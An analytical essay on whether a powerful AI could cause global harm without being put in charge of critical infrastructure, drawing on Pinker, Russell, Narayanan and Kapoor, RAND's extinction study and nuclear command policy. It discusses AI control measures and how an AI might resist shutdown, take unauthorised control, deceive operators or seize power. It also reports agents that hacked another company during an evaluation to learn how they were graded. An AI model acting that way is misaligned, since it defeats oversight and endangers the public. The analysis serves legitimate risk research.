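# Could a powerful AI cause global harm without being put in charge of critical infrastructure?

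## The claim that an AI is dangerous only if people put it in charge

Critics doubt for several reasons that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a worldwide catastrophe. Some think that sufficiently powerful machines will never exist, and others think that such machines would have no motive to do harm. Still others argue that an AI system, however clever, could damage the world only if people first put it in charge of the systems on which the world depends, and also left out the mechanisms that would stop it when something went wrong. On this view, people can avoid the danger by choosing differently. This claim has no settled name and is called "the authority argument" here.

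The psychologist Steven Pinker made this argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his essay for the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*. He writes that without human cooperation, even an AI that wanted power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". To improve itself, it would need faster processors, infrastructure to feed them and robotic machinery to act on the world, and it could get none of these unless people worked to give it "control of vast portions of the engineered world". Pinker allows that a malevolent, always-on, tamperproof doomsday computer is imaginable, and he advises against building one.

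Pinker also rejects stories in which an AI causes disaster by accident. In one, an AI given the job of maintaining the water level behind a dam floods a town. In another, an AI given the job of making paper clips turns everything within reach into paper clips, including people. Pinker calls these stories self-refuting because they require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine yet foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains yet misunderstands what its makers meant. Real engineers, he argues, work in a culture of safety. Governments and engineers learned from accident statistics, and death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century.

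Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. An AI system can act on the world only through things outside itself: machines, networks and people.
2. It can command enough of those things to do global harm only if people give it control of vital systems.
3. If failsafes are in place, even an AI with such control cannot do global harm.
4. People able to build a powerful AI will not give it that control untested and without failsafes.
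5. So global harm from an AI depends on a choice that people can decline to make, and they will very probably decline it.

Step 1 is hard to dispute. Pinker only implies step 3, but the argument depends on it, since people do put automatic systems in charge of important things. Step 4 is a forecast about people, and someone could reject it and still accept the other steps. The danger would then still depend on a human choice, though people might make that choice badly. Pinker has separate reasons to doubt that an AI would want power at all (he says being smart is not the same as wanting something), but the argument about control does not depend on them.

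The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues against step 4 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). He points out that the same culture of safety produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. When that culture does work, it is because people identify possible failures and find ways to prevent them, which is what those who warn about AI believe they are doing. Another problem with the accident statistics is that a society that learns from accidents must first have them and survive them. Societies have survived accidents with cars and factory machinery, but it is in question whether they would survive a harm that reaches the whole world at once.

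Russell's reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks also answers Pinker's point about a brilliant machine that makes elementary blunders. The machine may fully understand that its plan causes problems for people and carry it out anyway, if the objective people gave it does not take those problems into account. This seems right, and it shows that the accident stories are coherent, but it does not address the claim that somebody must first connect the machine to the dam.

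### What the terms mean

Much of the dispute comes from using one word for two different things. The example of a caretaker in a block of flats helps to separate them. His *capability* is what he is able to do if nothing restrains him, which includes mending the boiler, draining the pipes and picking a lock. His *authority* is what the owner lets him do without asking, which is only to run the boiler. His *access* is what he can in fact reach, with or without permission. This includes every flat, because the master key hangs on a hook in the boiler room. A *failsafe* is a mechanism outside him that stops or limits the damage when something goes wrong, such as the boiler valve that opens when the pressure rises too high, whatever he does or intends.

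If a caretaker ruins the heating in January, the forty households in his building suffer. *Global harm* means much greater damage, spread across many countries and serious enough to set civilisation back, with human extinction as the extreme case. A caretaker couldn't do that from one boiler room, though he might come closer if every building in the world had the same faulty boiler and he knew the fault.

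These terms apply to AI with little change. An AI system's capability is what it could do unrestrained, its authority is what the people running it permit it to do without asking them, and its access is whatever it can reach. An owner may truthfully say he never put the caretaker in charge of the flats, but the tenants are still at risk if the caretaker can reach the key on the hook.

A *safeguard* is any restriction on an AI, including failsafes, monitoring, required approvals and the refusals that developers train into a model. A *human in the loop* is a person who must approve an action before it happens, as when a caretaker has to phone the building's owner for permission to enter a flat. *Least privilege* is the computer security rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs, just as the owner might give the caretaker a key that opens only the boiler room. *Critical infrastructure*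 means systems whose loss would gravely harm a society, such as power, water, communications and finance. An *agent* is an AI model that is connected to tools and takes many steps towards a goal by itself. A chatbot that only returns text can affect the world through its readers, but an agent may also hold passwords, run programs and send messages, so what it can access matters much more.

### Control without alignment

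Pinker's version of the argument has a weakness, because it describes an AI that people have barely connected to anything, and developers now connect AI to a great deal. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, make a stronger version in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, to spread through the economy over decades, and to remain under human control.

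Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, by which they mean its ability to modify its environment. In their account, the feared loss of control has two stages. Growing capability gives AI systems more and more power, and powerful systems then escape human control. People who fear superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, tend to think that nobody can keep such a system from gaining power, so they put their hopes in *alignment*, which means getting an AI to act as its developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability is likely to keep growing indefinitely, but they would intervene at the first stage, by keeping capable systems from becoming powerful. If people can do that, they argue, an AI whose aims have gone wrong will be only a nuisance or cause a local accident.

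The methods for keeping AI under human control are mostly familiar from engineering. Fail-safes put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers halt operations when some measure passes a set threshold, as curbs on stock trading have done since the "flash crash" of 2010. Least privilege keeps an AI away from files and tools that its task does not require. Designers can make actions reversible. Auditors can examine a system before release, monitors can watch it afterwards, and simpler, more reliable AI systems can oversee more capable ones. When a task needs superhuman speed, as controlling a nuclear reactor does, engineers automate only the part that needs it and keep people in control of the whole system. AI would also be harder to control if it became superhuman at persuasion, but Narayanan and Kapoor predict that it will not be better than trained people at persuading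 others to act against their own interest.

"AI as Normal Technology" is skeptical of keeping a human in the loop. It argues that requiring a person to approve every action removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins the business. The same objection could apply to other safeguards, which also take money and time. The paper responds that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that regulation can add incentives where that isn't enough. It cites self-driving cars, where Waymo had both a strong safety record and commercial success, while Cruise and Uber's driving unit had worse records and dropped out. It also acknowledges that the market did not reward safety in social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to the product.

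The argument also depends on testing. Narayanan and Kapoor say a system has to perform reliably in less critical decisions before an organisation trusts it with consequential ones. In their example, someone who sends a robot for paper clips "as quickly as possible" and sees it attempt theft will shut it down and redesign it. Such testing would not catch a system that behaved well in tests and badly later. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can handle during development and use, partly with the help of other AI. They may be right, but the safety of giving a system more control later still depends on how well people can detect deception in the earlier trials.

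The essay does not cover military AI, because that field has classified capabilities and its own dynamics. It also concedes that a single agent in charge of almost every consumer device might cause catastrophic data loss, and treats that as a reason to avoid concentrating power in this way.

Narayanan and Kapoor restated the position in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so individuals, firms and governments can intervene at many points. They also wrote that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems", and that an AI cannot overcome them by improving its own design. At the time, they thought control without alignment did not "even seem particularly hard".

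This view improves on the brain in a vat because it allows for AI that acts widely in the world, in bounded roles, and it is meant to hold even for an AI that rewrites itself. But the words "and should be" add an instruction to a description of the world, and the claim is reassuring only where somebody has followed that instruction. According to a footnote in the same guide, the whole thesis might be wrong, and this is more likely if AI systems do come to improve themselves recursively.

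Their position has since shifted. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, separates the economic case from the case about misuse. Offices and hospitals adopt AI slowly, which protects people from hasty deployment, but attackers don't have to go through a slow adoption process. The danger from attackers depends on the balance between offence and defence, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be "at real risk". They would respond mainly by building resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm, through measures such as AI-assisted testing of defences, payments to people who report flaws, and screening of orders for synthetic biology. They argue that restricting the models themselves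 would gain little time, because models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only months.

Conceding that an attacker could use an AI agent considerably weakens the claim that an AI is dangerous only if people put it in charge. An attacker can give his own agent full authority to act for him, even though neither of them has any authority over the power grid. The dangerous choice is then the attacker's, and the grid's owners can't prevent it by declining to put an AI in charge of the grid.

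*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which Kapoor and Narayanan published on 14 September 2026, goes further. That summer, it had emerged that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had reached the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan now write that they were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". Controlling AI agents had not seemed hard to them in 2025, but they now consider it "not a solved problem". They also write that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company develops and tests a model. A rule that assumes risk begins with public release will miss the risks of *internal deployment*, a developer's use of its own model inside the company, often before release.

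Kapoor and Narayanan have not given up the main claim. They maintain that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident and that, with enough investment, control can keep pace with capability. They are also somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. However, the incident has made one part of Pinker's essay out of date. In 2019 he could describe AI as fit only for narrow problems that need no stepwise reasoning, and note that no program had made a move to take over the lab.

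### Three cells that the argument counts as safe

The authority argument depends on two conditions, a grant of control and the absence of failsafes. Setting them against each other gives four possibilities.

| | No failsafes | Failsafes in place |
|---|---|---|
| People grant control of vital systems | Global harm is possible. The authority argument puts all the danger here. | Safe, according to the argument, because the failsafes stop the AI in time. |
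| People withhold control of vital systems | Safe, according to the argument, because the AI has nothing to do the harm with. | Safe, according to the argument, on both grounds. |

The question is whether global harm can come from the other three cells. Both conditions are matters of degree. An AI may handle a power company's bills but not its turbines, and a failsafe may cover one fault but miss another. The rows also show only an AI's authority, meaning what people permit it to do, so an AI in the lower row may still be able to access things that nobody meant it to reach.

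Hardly anyone disputes that a powerful AI could well cause global harm if people gave it control of the grid, the water supply and the banks, with no failsafes. That makes control without failsafes *sufficient* for the danger, but the authority argument also needs it to be *necessary*. Stories of disaster after people hand over control support only the first claim. However many there are, they don't show that global harm is impossible when people withhold control or build in failsafes. Similarly, a caretaker who has every key and answers to nobody can wreck a building, but a caretaker with no keys can still damage it by blocking the drains.

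Pinker supports this claim by arguing that an AI could not get processors, infrastructure and robots without human help. An AI would need these to keep running and improving itself without people, but it might need none of them to do enormous damage by accident or on somebody's orders. The argument is therefore much stronger against a lasting AI takeover than against global harm in general.

The word "cooperation" is also ambiguous. In a wide sense it covers the clerk who fills an order, the firm that rents out a server and the employee who opens an attachment, and an AI almost certainly does need that kind of cooperation to do anything large. But none of those people has put an AI in charge of a vital system, or would recognise when they could have refused to. The argument is plausible in this wide sense, but it is reassuring only if "cooperation" means putting an AI in charge, and the two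 senses are easy to confuse. People can see this problem without believing that machines will rebel. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay sceptical of attempts to put a probability on AI catastrophe, accepts that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage".

There are four replies to the authority argument. The first is that people will hand over control. The writer Duncan Sabien has argued this, and *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 forum response to Narayanan and Kapoor, says people are already doing so. The second is that an AI can take control nobody gave it, by breaking into systems or using access its operators overlooked. The third is that an AI can cause harm without controlling vital systems, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The fourth is that failsafes can fail because of bad design, neglect or an AI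 that finds a way around them.

These replies apply to different steps of the authority argument. If people will hand control over, step 4 is false, but the danger is still confined to the same cell as in that argument, and better decisions would remove it. If an AI can take control, or do global harm without it, step 2 is false and the whole lower row becomes dangerous. If failsafes fail, step 3 is false. Someone could accept any one of these replies and reject the others, and the right precautions depend on which one they accept.

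### Switching the machine off

The simplest failsafe is the off switch. Alan Turing, who helped found computer science, raised the possibility of keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Russell quotes the remark and observes that Turing did not put much faith in the idea. Turing thought that even if it worked, human beings should feel greatly humbled as a species.

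Russell answers that a superintelligent machine will already have thought of the switch and taken steps to prevent its use. Being switched off would stop it from achieving almost any objective people had given it, so it would have a reason to stay on even if it had no fear of death. He compares trying to "just switch it off" to trying to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go-playing program, just by putting stones on the right squares.

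Russell's comparison with Go shows why a capable AI might work against its own shutdown, but it is less helpful in showing how it could do so. In Go, both players can place a stone anywhere on the board. A machine in a data centre can use only the access that people have given it or that it can gain, so it might foresee being switched off and still be unable to prevent it. Whether it could succeed depends on whether it can take control that nobody granted.

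The disagreement has hardly changed since, although both sides now argue from real systems. Gyges (2026) argues in *AI Isn't That Dangerous* that people can unplug today's AI because it needs them to supply electricity, hardware and maintenance around the clock. Gyges describes rogue AI as AI that someone forgot to turn off or was not watching, and proposes making companies watch it, as the law does with airlines, banks and power plants. Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, takes the other side in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*. He says a shutdown requires someone to trace the harmful act to an AI agent, find its hardware and whoever is responsible for it, and have some way to force that hardware off. An agent might run in a country that will not act, on a network of hijacked computers, or on anonymous servers paid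 for in cryptocurrency.

Gyges and Joseph are probably talking about different machines. Gyges has in mind the largest systems, which cost millions of dollars to run in buildings that everyone can find. Joseph's hypothetical examples fit an agent that has escaped control, or one whose owner does not want it stopped. Neither says much about timing, which may matter more than location. Somebody has to notice the trouble before shutting the machine down, and shutting it down does not undo what it has already done.

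General argument can add little more, because the answer depends so much on what particular systems can do and what obstacles they actually face. Five questions help distinguish one case from another.

1. What was the AI capable of, if nothing restrained it?
2. What authority had people given it, and did its access go further than that?
3. Which failsafes stood in its way, and did they work independently of the AI's own good behaviour?
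4. What harm followed or could follow, and how far short of global harm did it fall?
5. What stopped it? A failsafe that held is some evidence about the next system as well. If the AI was simply not capable enough, or somebody happened to be looking, a more capable successor may not stop at the same point.

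## RAND's study of what an AI would need in order to cause extinction

Pinker argued from what an AI would lack if nobody helped it. Three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its cold war work on nuclear strategy, instead asked what an AI that was trying to kill every human being would need in order to succeed. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published their analysis in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer, the lead author, summarised it for general readers. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) includes many of the report's own conclusions, but its headline is misleading because the researchers analysed scenarios on paper and did not run a wargame.

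Both of Vermeer's co-authors had worked on RAND's assessment of global catastrophic risks (RAND, 2024), Lathrop on AI and Moon on nuclear war. Vermeer says the team began as sceptics. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they gave no probability because they doubted that such forecasts help anyone make policy.

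One convincing scenario would refute a hypothesis of this kind, but a few failed attempts to find one would not prove it. The word "conclusively" also makes it harder to refute, since a merely plausible scenario would not be enough. The study examined three means of destruction already seen as threats to human existence: nuclear war, disease and global warming.

### The three scenarios

In the nuclear case they granted the AI a great deal. They supposed that it could somehow launch every warhead in the world, more than 12,000 of them in nine countries. Simple division shows why the explosions alone would not be enough:

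8,000,000,000 people ÷ 12,000 warheads ≈ 670,000 people per warhead

Each weapon would have to kill that many people on average and leave no survivors. A weapon detonated over the centre of a giant city might come close, but much of humanity lives in villages and small towns, where no single explosion could reach so many. Radioactive fallout and nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail, would have to kill everyone else. Vermeer says there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. That comparison is suggestive but not decisive, since less ash might still be enough to kill a species that depends on farming. The RAND researchers could find "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints"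 and cause extinction by this route. Some people would probably survive and might rebuild.

The sum for disease is similar. Suppose that a pathogen infects everyone alive and kills 99.99 per cent of them:

8,100,000,000 × 0.0001 = 810,000 survivors

Vermeer thinks a population of a few thousand could eventually revive the species. If the minimum is 5,000, a pathogen that spares one person in 10,000 would leave about 800,000 people alive, 160 times that minimum. To leave only 5,000, it would have to spare just one person in 1.6 million. But survivors would be scattered. At one in 10,000, a city of a million would have a hundred people left, most of them strangers to one another, so the total number of survivors probably overstates humanity's chances of recovery.

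RAND's researchers took the pathogen scenario more seriously than the nuclear one. They judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. The main obstacle they saw was that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to find and kill them by other means. The researchers could not determine whether this was a likely path to extinction, but they could not rule it out.

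Ordinary climate change did not meet their test, because people could move, if necessary to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes would leave nowhere on Earth habitable, which is less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year. The comparison suggests that industry could produce this much, but the AI would have to hide an industry of roughly that size from international monitors. The authors called warming from these gases "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but they found it unclear how an AI would help to bring it about.

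A more capable AI would overcome some of the obstacles in these scenarios more easily than others. Greater capability would not increase the number of existing warheads, but it might help an AI deceive monitors and find isolated communities. Improvements in AI should therefore affect the conclusion about nuclear weapons less than the other two.

All three verdicts also depend on considering each method separately, and the report acknowledges that a capable enemy might combine them. A pathogen would not need to stay more than 99 per cent lethal, for instance, if nuclear weapons then hit the places where survivors had gathered. A small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so extinction could follow long after the attack.

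### The four requirements

From these scenarios the authors drew up a list of what the AI would need.

1. It would need the objective of causing extinction.
2. It would need control of the key physical systems that create the threat, such as the means of launching nuclear weapons or the plants that make chemicals.
3. It would need to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
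4. It would need to carry on without people to maintain it, because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had begun to collapse.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail to cause extinction. Vermeer adds that somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. Developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous, and they have seen systems capable of scheming and deception.

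The first item is why Vermeer says that none of the three scenarios could happen by accident. Reaching the last isolated communities, or hiding gas production on an industrial scale, would take a sustained effort to cause extinction. This gives some support to Pinker, who dismissed stories in which an AI destroys humanity because of a badly worded instruction. It doesn't rule out harmful accidents that many people would survive.

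The fourth item resembles Pinker's remark about a brain in a vat, and Gyges's point that AI needs people to supply its electricity and repairs. In the disease scenario, RAND's researchers expected the infrastructure that AI now depends on to shut down once enough people had died, which would be a serious obstacle for an AI that still had survivors to hunt. It is less clear why the gas scenario needs this item. Gases that last for centuries would keep heating the planet after the AI had stopped running, and The Sociable's separate list of minimum capabilities for that scenario does not include survival without people.

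### Control that nobody granted

Under the second item, an AI that wants to kill everyone must control dangerous physical systems, but the item doesn't specify how the AI gets that control. Refusing to hand those systems over therefore may not be enough to keep people safe, so the item doesn't confirm the authority argument.

Vermeer and his colleagues considered three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. In the first, a government deliberately puts AI models into its decision-making chain. In the second, people still make the decision, but the AI deceives them with propaganda about an adversary or with false technical data and signals. In the third, the AI gains unauthorised control through computer networks when nuclear safeguards are weak. Only the first involves people putting an AI in charge, leaving aside the question of who can actually order a launch.

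The Sociable's summary reads as if all three had to happen, with people giving the AI decision-making powers, the AI deceiving those same people, and somebody giving it access to the systems that control the weapons. RAND presented them as alternatives. The difference matters because refusing to grant the decision-making powers would block the whole path if all three were necessary, but only the first route if any one were enough.

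In the disease scenario, the report says, the AI would also need either human assistance or robots capable of general physical work. The people helping would not need to know what they were helping to do, and the report considers it plausible that various human actors could one day carry out such an attack themselves. As for robots, a separate RAND paper warns policymakers that millions of machines already in use might need only a software update to serve a hostile AI. Their owners would have bought them to sweep floors or move boxes, without deciding to put an AI in charge of anything dangerous.

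So the RAND study supports half of step 2 in the authority argument. An AI does have to command things outside itself, and to cause extinction it has to command a lot of them. The study doesn't establish the other half, that an AI can command them only if people give it control, and two of its three nuclear routes assume the opposite. Scenarios on paper can't settle whether an AI could seize such control or persuade people to exercise it on its behalf.

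Vermeer's advice fits this reading. He opposes shutting down AI development as a precaution, because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, tighter limits on greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and research on AI safety. Most of these measures would make the dangerous things scarcer or easier to monitor, which helps whether an AI gets them by permission, by theft or through a person.

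### Harm that leaves most people alive

Vermeer writes that a global catastrophe or the collapse of society "was not enough for us", because the team was interested only in human extinction. This was a reasonable choice, given how many people had been talking about extinction, but it means we can learn very little from the study about less severe global harm.

Global harm can fall far short of extinction. A disaster that killed one person in a hundred would kill about 81 million people, but it would not come close to the extinction RAND studied. RAND's researchers judged that a nuclear war fought with every warhead on Earth would probably not cause extinction either, yet Vermeer calls such a war cataclysmic. The study therefore doesn't show that AI could not do worldwide damage, since this scenario is itself an example of such damage.

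In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) take catastrophic risk from AI seriously, but they also insist that extinction needs its own argument. Anyone who predicts it, they argue, has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, and evidence that AI could cause severe disruption does not explain this. They also distinguish extinction from two other permanent losses: the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a state in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, with no real influence over their future and no way to regain it. Public discussion often blurs these outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who estimate the chance of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society.

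Evidence that an AI could cause serious harm doesn't prove that it could cause extinction. An AI could also face obstacles to causing extinction and still be able to cause serious harm. RAND's four requirements look quite different for global harm that most people survive.

| RAND's requirement for extinction | Does lesser global harm require it? |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | No. An accident, a narrower aim or a person's orders could be enough. |
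| Control of key physical systems | In part. The harm needs some route into the world, but the AI might take that route without permission or act through people. |
| Persuading people and hiding | Sometimes. A slow plan needs secrecy and helpers, but a fast one may be over before anyone can respond. |
| Carrying on without people | No. The AI need not outlast the damage, and most of the people who maintain it would still be alive. |

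Global harm short of extinction would not require two of the four conditions, and would require only weaker versions of the other two. The study's main reassurance, that all four would be difficult to meet at once, therefore does not apply to it. This doesn't make such harm likely, or even show that an AI could cause it.

RAND's researchers distinguish global catastrophe from extinction. RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), which introduced its earlier assessment, begins with risks that could significantly harm or set back civilisation and says that only some of them raise the prospect of extinction. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as the failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic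 consequences. An event can meet that definition without causing extinction.

Vermeer also co-wrote *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which deals with a crisis of this lesser kind. It describes four runs of a two-hour exercise, set 12 to 18 months in the future, in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the American president's national security advisers. In the first half, a huge cyberattack strikes driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the controls of water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks come in from around the world. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that the attack was carried out by AI agents that nobody controls, and that these agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories.

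The designers wrote the agents' success into the script, so the exercise is no evidence that such an attack is possible, but it is more informative about the response. The players, who had experience of government, could not choose a policy until they knew who was responsible. An attack by China would be an act of war, whereas rogue agents would call for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks, and the players did not think the United States could prepare for both. They wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but they didn't know which those were and doubted that the government could do it. Many of them thought that once agents had spread so far, an effective response might be nearly impossible. Joseph raised similar difficulties about the off switch.

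In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (November 2025), Vermeer considers what a government might do at that point. He describes a threat to human well-being or the continuity of government, which again falls short of extinction. He examines a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which would disable electronics over a wide area, a shutdown of the global internet, and the release of specialised AI to fight the rogue one. The first two would themselves cut off vital services, so even a successful response could cause global harm.

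### The Dutch surrender of 1940

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to human survival, replied to the study a month after it appeared. It agreed that the important question is what an AI could do, whatever its aims. It also thought the full report was more nuanced than Vermeer's summary, noting that the report treats both deception of the people who control nuclear weapons and unauthorised control of the weapons as serious risks.

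One of its objections was that an AI far more intelligent than RAND's researchers would have no reason to confine itself to the three methods they had thought of. That is a fair warning against overconfidence, since three cases could never prove the study's hypothesis. But the objection is hard to act on. Even a very intelligent machine has to work with the materials that exist, and a critic who thinks there is a fourth method can make a much stronger case by describing it.

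The Observatory does describe one. Those who seize power, it argues, rarely do so by killing all their subjects. They show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which by its count killed 1,150 people, after which a country of 9 million surrendered:

1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013 per cent

Roughly one inhabitant in 8,000 had died in the Dutch case. In RAND's disease scenario, by contrast, only one person in 10,000 survives, and the study still does not count that as extinction. If an AI could gain control of the world with a death rate anywhere near as low as the Dutch one, it could cause extinction afterwards by any means it chose. Isolated communities and scattered populations would then offer much less protection, because the AI would have unlimited time to find them.

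This does expose a gap in the study. Vermeer and his colleagues pictured an attack on people who were still free to respond, and gave little attention to an attack on people who had already submitted. Permanently losing control would also be a disaster, even if nobody died afterwards.

The example is much weaker as evidence that an AI could get that far. Germany had invaded the Netherlands four days before the bombing raid, and its commanders were threatening to bomb Utrecht next. The raid persuaded the Dutch command to surrender because a German army was already fighting in the country and could exploit the victory, and more bombers were ready to fly. The figure of 0.013 per cent therefore measures how many further deaths it took to end a contest that superior force had nearly decided, and leaves out what it took to assemble that force. An AI with a comparable army would already have the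 physical control that, under the authority argument, only people can give it, so using the example this way assumes what is in dispute.

The Observatory suggests that an AI might gain strength by manipulating what people believe through traditional and social media, until they no longer wanted to resist. It might also steal from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people to do the physical work. The German occupation of the Netherlands makes this somewhat plausible, because Dutch civil servants kept running much of the country under German orders, and a small number of rulers can govern a large population if officials obey. But those officials knew that soldiers could enforce the orders. An AI would need a substitute for the soldiers or a way to get obedience without them, and nobody has yet shown that stolen money, persuasion and hijacked robots would provide either.

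## Nuclear weapons and military targeting: who keeps the decision

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of people deliberately withholding authority from AI. President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the United States and China had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). A large nuclear war would be a global harm even if RAND's researchers are right that some people would survive it. The authority argument therefore depends on step 4, the forecast that people will not hand over control, more here than anywhere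 else. So far, that forecast looks right about the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

The sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons. It leaves out the satellites and computers that warn of an attack and the intelligence and advice that leaders receive, and it does not define human control. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* calls the sentence an encouraging precedent, but argues that leaders would at least need to know when an AI had produced an assessment, be able to challenge it, and have the time and authority to disregard it.

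The United States had already promised more than this on its own. According to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026), the US 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers the warnings and advice that come before the decision. SIPRI (2025) describes a working paper from the same year in which France, Britain and the United States made a similar commitment. These are policy statements, which a later government can drop.

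Congress then put a version into the defence act for 2025. According to AGORA's summary, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, the section makes it American policy that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards or the checking of commands, and that the president's decisions on nuclear use should still require positive human actions. But the section's heading calls it a "sense of Congress", a statement of Congress's view, and it does not keep AI out of the stages before a decision. The advocacy group Encode, which helped develop the provision, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

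Russia's position is less clear. Earlier in 2024, Paul Dean, an American arms control official, publicly asked Russia and China to match the Western declarations, according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* counts Russia among the five recognised nuclear powers that have affirmed the principle of human control, and says that India and Pakistan have issued similar statements, though the wording varies. Of the nuclear-armed states, that leaves only Israel and North Korea. Sixty countries signed when a summit in Seoul affirmed human control in September 2024, but the United States, Britain and France were the only permanent members of the Security Council to do so, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

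The same governments have been less willing to accept rules that others write. The UN General Assembly passed resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command, by 118 votes to 9, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* lists Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among those against, and China, India and Pakistan as abstaining. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, thinks the major nuclear states wanted to avoid commitments that might constrain them later. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) found broad agreement that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions, but states had not yet defined which actions that covers.

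### From a sensor to an order

It matters which actions they mean, because a nuclear decision comes at the end of a chain of roughly five steps, though the details differ between countries.

1. **Sensors.** Satellites pick up the heat of a rocket motor soon after launch. Ground radars see the missile some minutes later, when it rises above their horizon.
2. **Warning.** Computers compare the signals with known patterns, and officers at a warning centre judge whether to report an attack. AI could help to tell a missile from a forest fire, a satellite launch or a trick of the light.
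3. **Assessment.** Senior officers set the warning beside other intelligence and ask who would attack, and why now. AI could summarise the intelligence or estimate what an adversary intends.
4. **Advice.** Commanders brief the leader and present options. AI could draft the options and predict how the enemy would answer each one.
5. **Order.** The leader decides and proves his identity with codes, and crews check the order and carry it out.

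A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take half that or less. After officers check the warning and reach the president, he might have under ten minutes left to decide.

The Biden–Xi statement clearly applies to the fifth step, the leader's order. An AI with no authority over that order could still have produced nearly all the information the leader has when he gives it.

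The best-known false alarm happened at the second step. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The computer reported one missile launched from the United States and then four more. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he had no power to launch anything. He told them it was false. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not fully trust such a new system, and that the ground radars showed nothing. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

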